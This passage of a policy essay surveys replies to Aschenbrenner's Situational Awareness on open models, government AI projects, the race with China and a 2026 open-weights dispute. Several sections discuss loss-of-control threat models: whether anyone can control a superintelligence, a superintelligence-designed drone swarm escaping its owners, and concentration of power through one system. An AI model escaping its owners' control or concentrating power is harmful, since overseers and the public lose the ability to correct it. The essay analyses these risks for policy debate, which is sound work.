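Few people who responded to Aschenbrenner said much about open models. Most argued about the race with China, the government project and whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Some simply admired the essays. Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner on OpenAI's superalignment team, called them "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*.

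### Replies on open models

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the fullest response from the safety side. In June 2024 he reviewed the interview in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and then the essays in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, after showing Aschenbrenner a draft. He summarized Aschenbrenner's view as being that open source is "a distraction" because open developers can't keep up, so they can have their "years-behind toys" and only the major laboratories need protection.

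Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Aschenbrenner. He estimated about a 70% chance that open models would fall further behind, because of rising computing costs. If they did, he thought there was a 75% chance that nobody would need to do much about them. Together, these estimates imply only a little over a 50% chance of the outcome Aschenbrenner expected, in which open models are far behind and mostly harmless. Mowshowitz was more worried about open models keeping up, which he called trickier, and wrote that in a true race "we obviously cannot abide it". Open models have since stayed within months of the frontier, so the case that worried him now matters more, but he did not say how he would handle it.

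In his review of the interview, Mowshowitz mentions, without objecting, the plan to release models that are a few years old. He does object to the related idea that only military uses of superintelligence are dangerous and that everyone can share the civilian ones, because many civilian uses look dangerous to him too.

Other readers thought America would beat China by being more open. Mowshowitz reports that many people said so on Twitter, and that Ritwik Gupta praised the essays but held that real innovation happens in the open. Mowshowitz found this baffling, since China can copy whatever America publishes, though he accepted that openness speeds up development and spreads useful AI. I think he is right on the narrow question of keeping a lead, because America gains little advantage from a method that China can also read.

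But a country might reasonably prefer faster progress to a longer lead, which may be what Gupta meant. By 2026, American companies could also copy from China, since the strongest open models were Chinese and could be downloaded in the US.

The most direct criticism of the forecast is a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, which objects that near-future AI scenarios ignore or play down open models. Its author credits Aschenbrenner with mentioning open source but complains that he treats it as a side note, and writes that his prediction of a widening gap "is not holding up well so far".

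The author likes open-source software and does not want to regulate open models today, but considers the narrow gap between open and frontier models bad news. North Korea or Iran may never train a frontier model, but either could combine a year-old one with its army and hackers. Slowing frontier development could make this worse, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligence able to defend it while dangerous open models were already in circulation. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to use part of America's lead for such a slowdown.

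Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027 (a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years), replied in the comments. He thought that in 2028 a minor laboratory might release a model equivalent to the frontier models of February 2027. By then, he argued, an army of superintelligences would probably catch any terrorists who used it to build a bioweapon, and would know how to limit the damage if it missed them. He said twice that he was not confident of this. He said he would worry much more about the years before 2028 if someone could show him ten groups that wanted to build a supervirus and lacked only the expertise.

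Kokotajlo was defending his own scenario, but his reply also makes a better case for a two-year delay than Aschenbrenner did. His argument works only if a superintelligence exists, obeys its owners and watches everyone closely. If progress stalls just short of superintelligence, people could download a model able to help make a virus before anyone had defenses against it.

### Does secrecy put too much power in one place?

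The venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues in *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever* that people should develop superintelligences in the open and share the research, data and systems with everyone, which goes far beyond releasing older models. The subtitle calls Aschenbrenner "dangerously wrong". Wenger probably wrote it in late 2024 or later, since he discusses the cost of letting models reason at length.

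Wenger thinks the safest number of superintelligences is zero, but that capitalism and nationalism make zero unattainable. He thinks the most dangerous number is one, and that a secret national project leads to that outcome. Suppose a superintelligence designs a swarm of billions of tiny drones and its owners lose control of it. If there is no other superintelligence, they must ask the one that designed the swarm to stop it. If there are others, one might build a defense or disable the first superintelligence.

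He puts numbers on this. If each of $n$ other systems has an independent chance $p$ of stopping the swarm, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

When $p$ is 90%, a single extra system gives a 90% chance of success. When $p$ is 10%, it takes 22 of them.

This argument assumes the systems are "independent", but twenty-two versions of one downloaded model would probably share the same blind spots, so they could all fail together. The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If each of 22 systems had a 1% chance of starting a catastrophe that nobody could stop, the total risk would be about 20%. More systems therefore help only if defenders can usually undo what attackers do, which is the condition Aschenbrenner attached to releasing older models. Wenger accepts that open models might help someone make a biological weapon in a garage. He answers that more models also mean more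 ways to detect an outbreak and find a cure, and that people can start preparing now for known threats.

Aschenbrenner had said in the interview that without the government, the two or three companies able to afford the computers would be in charge. The public would then have to hope for "a benevolent private dictator", in Mowshowitz's summary. He added that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that several closely matched companies would recreate the race he feared with China.

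Aschenbrenner has a point about cost. Artzi (2026) makes a similar point in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, without discussing Aschenbrenner: programmers can donate their time to open-source software, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a model. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that if open developers depend on distillation, closed companies are paying much of the cost. Wenger does not say who would pay for an open superintelligence.

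A few companies can train models that millions of people then run. A company that has released a model's weights cannot take them back or cut off a customer it dislikes, which limits its power over current users. It has more power over the next model, because most of those users could not afford to train one themselves.

Mowshowitz agrees with Aschenbrenner that whoever controls superintelligence is in effect the government, and for that reason he doubts Aschenbrenner's proposal for a national project. Aschenbrenner trusts Congress and the courts to restrain the project, but Mowshowitz asks whether anyone in either would control access to the system. If not, the project could escape their control as easily as a company could. Aschenbrenner makes a good case that private development would concentrate power too, but he does not show that a government project would be safer.

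### The race with China and the government project

Safety researchers mostly share Aschenbrenner's alarm about security. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he agrees that superintelligence may be 5 to 15 years away and that developers must make "IP security and closure a top priority". Another MIRI employee, in *Situational Awareness Summarized*, calls this response representative of MIRI's view.

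Bensinger and Aschenbrenner disagree about what to do once frontier AI development is secured. Bensinger thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so whoever won the race to build one would die along with everyone else. He wants an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI. As a first step, governments would confine frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters. His plan leaves some room for open models, since people might still rent chips in those clusters to load and modify them, but the authorities could shut down the hardware.

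Cheap training would make that hard to enforce. A reader of the 2025 LessWrong post pointed to a tiny model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training. Inspectors would find a project of that size much harder to detect than a billion-dollar cluster, although a tiny model that is good at high-school mathematics is far from a superintelligence.

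In the comments under his post, Bensinger compares Aschenbrenner's plan to opening a thirty-digit combination lock, since a large bureaucracy would have to solve a series of unfamiliar scientific problems within a few years. He argues that a ban would be easier for governments because they ban things all the time. Aschenbrenner had called a safety treaty "fanciful" in his essays because either side could break it and race ahead. Strong open models strengthen this objection, because a country that broke the treaty could start from a model it had already downloaded.

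Mowshowitz gave probabilities for most of Aschenbrenner's claims, with a warning that he held them loosely:

| Aschenbrenner's claim | Mowshowitz's probability |
|---|---|
| A foreign state could easily break into the laboratories | 95% |
| The methods laboratories had in 2024 will matter for building superintelligence | 45% |
| The government will take at least partial control, if the timeline is right | 70% |
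| America and China have no good deal available | 60% |
| Alignment is an ordinary engineering problem | 20% |

Mowshowitz disagrees with Aschenbrenner about secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect methods before weights, but Mowshowitz suspects that he overrates the value of 2024's methods and underrates that of its models. A thief could already have used GPT-4's weights for research and business. Mowshowitz still wants the government to insist on much better security, and thinks this would be right even if AGI were far away. He also wants America to seek a deal with China, partly because data centers are large enough for each country to monitor the other's.

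Others he quotes also distinguish security from racing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, praised much of the analysis but called racing China "one of the literally worst things someone could try to achieve". The journalist Kelsey Piper thought it equally outrageous to call worries about Chinese espionage racist and to start an arms race for fear that someone else would win it.

Aschenbrenner says in his defense that he was mainly predicting a government project. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects that defense, arguing that his talk of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The effect of one set of essays is hard to measure, though, and Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that both American parties already agreed on the need to beat China.

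In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, from July 2024, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts most of the forecast but denies that it leads to a government takeover. He compares AI to electricity, which every army needs and private companies supply. Governments keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. He cites a software engineering test in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while Devin, an agent built around a model, solved 14% to 23%. He argues that a military could likewise add its own secret data and tools to a model that anyone can buy.

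If Tabarrok is right, much of the industry could stay open without giving away weapons. His argument holds as long as models need a lot of extra work to become dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability suggests that they already need less than they did in 2024.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The dispute that began in July 2026 shows which of Aschenbrenner's premises each side now accepts, though the texts in it are not replies to him. It began with the release of Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, companies including Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face urged Washington not to restrict open models. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), counts 235 signatories. The signatories share Aschenbrenner's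 view that open models spread the benefits of AI, and admit that nobody can recall released weights. But they think that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign, answered three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He shares Aschenbrenner's fear of an authoritarian government getting ahead, but considers open weights nearly irrelevant to it, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also doubts that openness favors defenders in biology, where an attacker might need little time and a defense could take years.

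Scott Alexander, a blogger in the AI safety movement, wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that August that he was neutral and that most safety organizations had quietly stayed neutral too. He accepts Aschenbrenner's idea that a lag gives people time to prepare, but he puts the lag at about six months and thinks it helps only if the closed models are under control. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but he would wait for a small disaster to change minds because he thinks a campaign for a ban now would use up political capital and fail. He admits that AI might improve so fast that the first biological attack is a huge one. Amodei would rather test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Such tests would provide the missing way to check whether Aschenbrenner's condition about attackers and defenders is met. Like Alexander, Amodei doesn't expect a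 gap of years, because he thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
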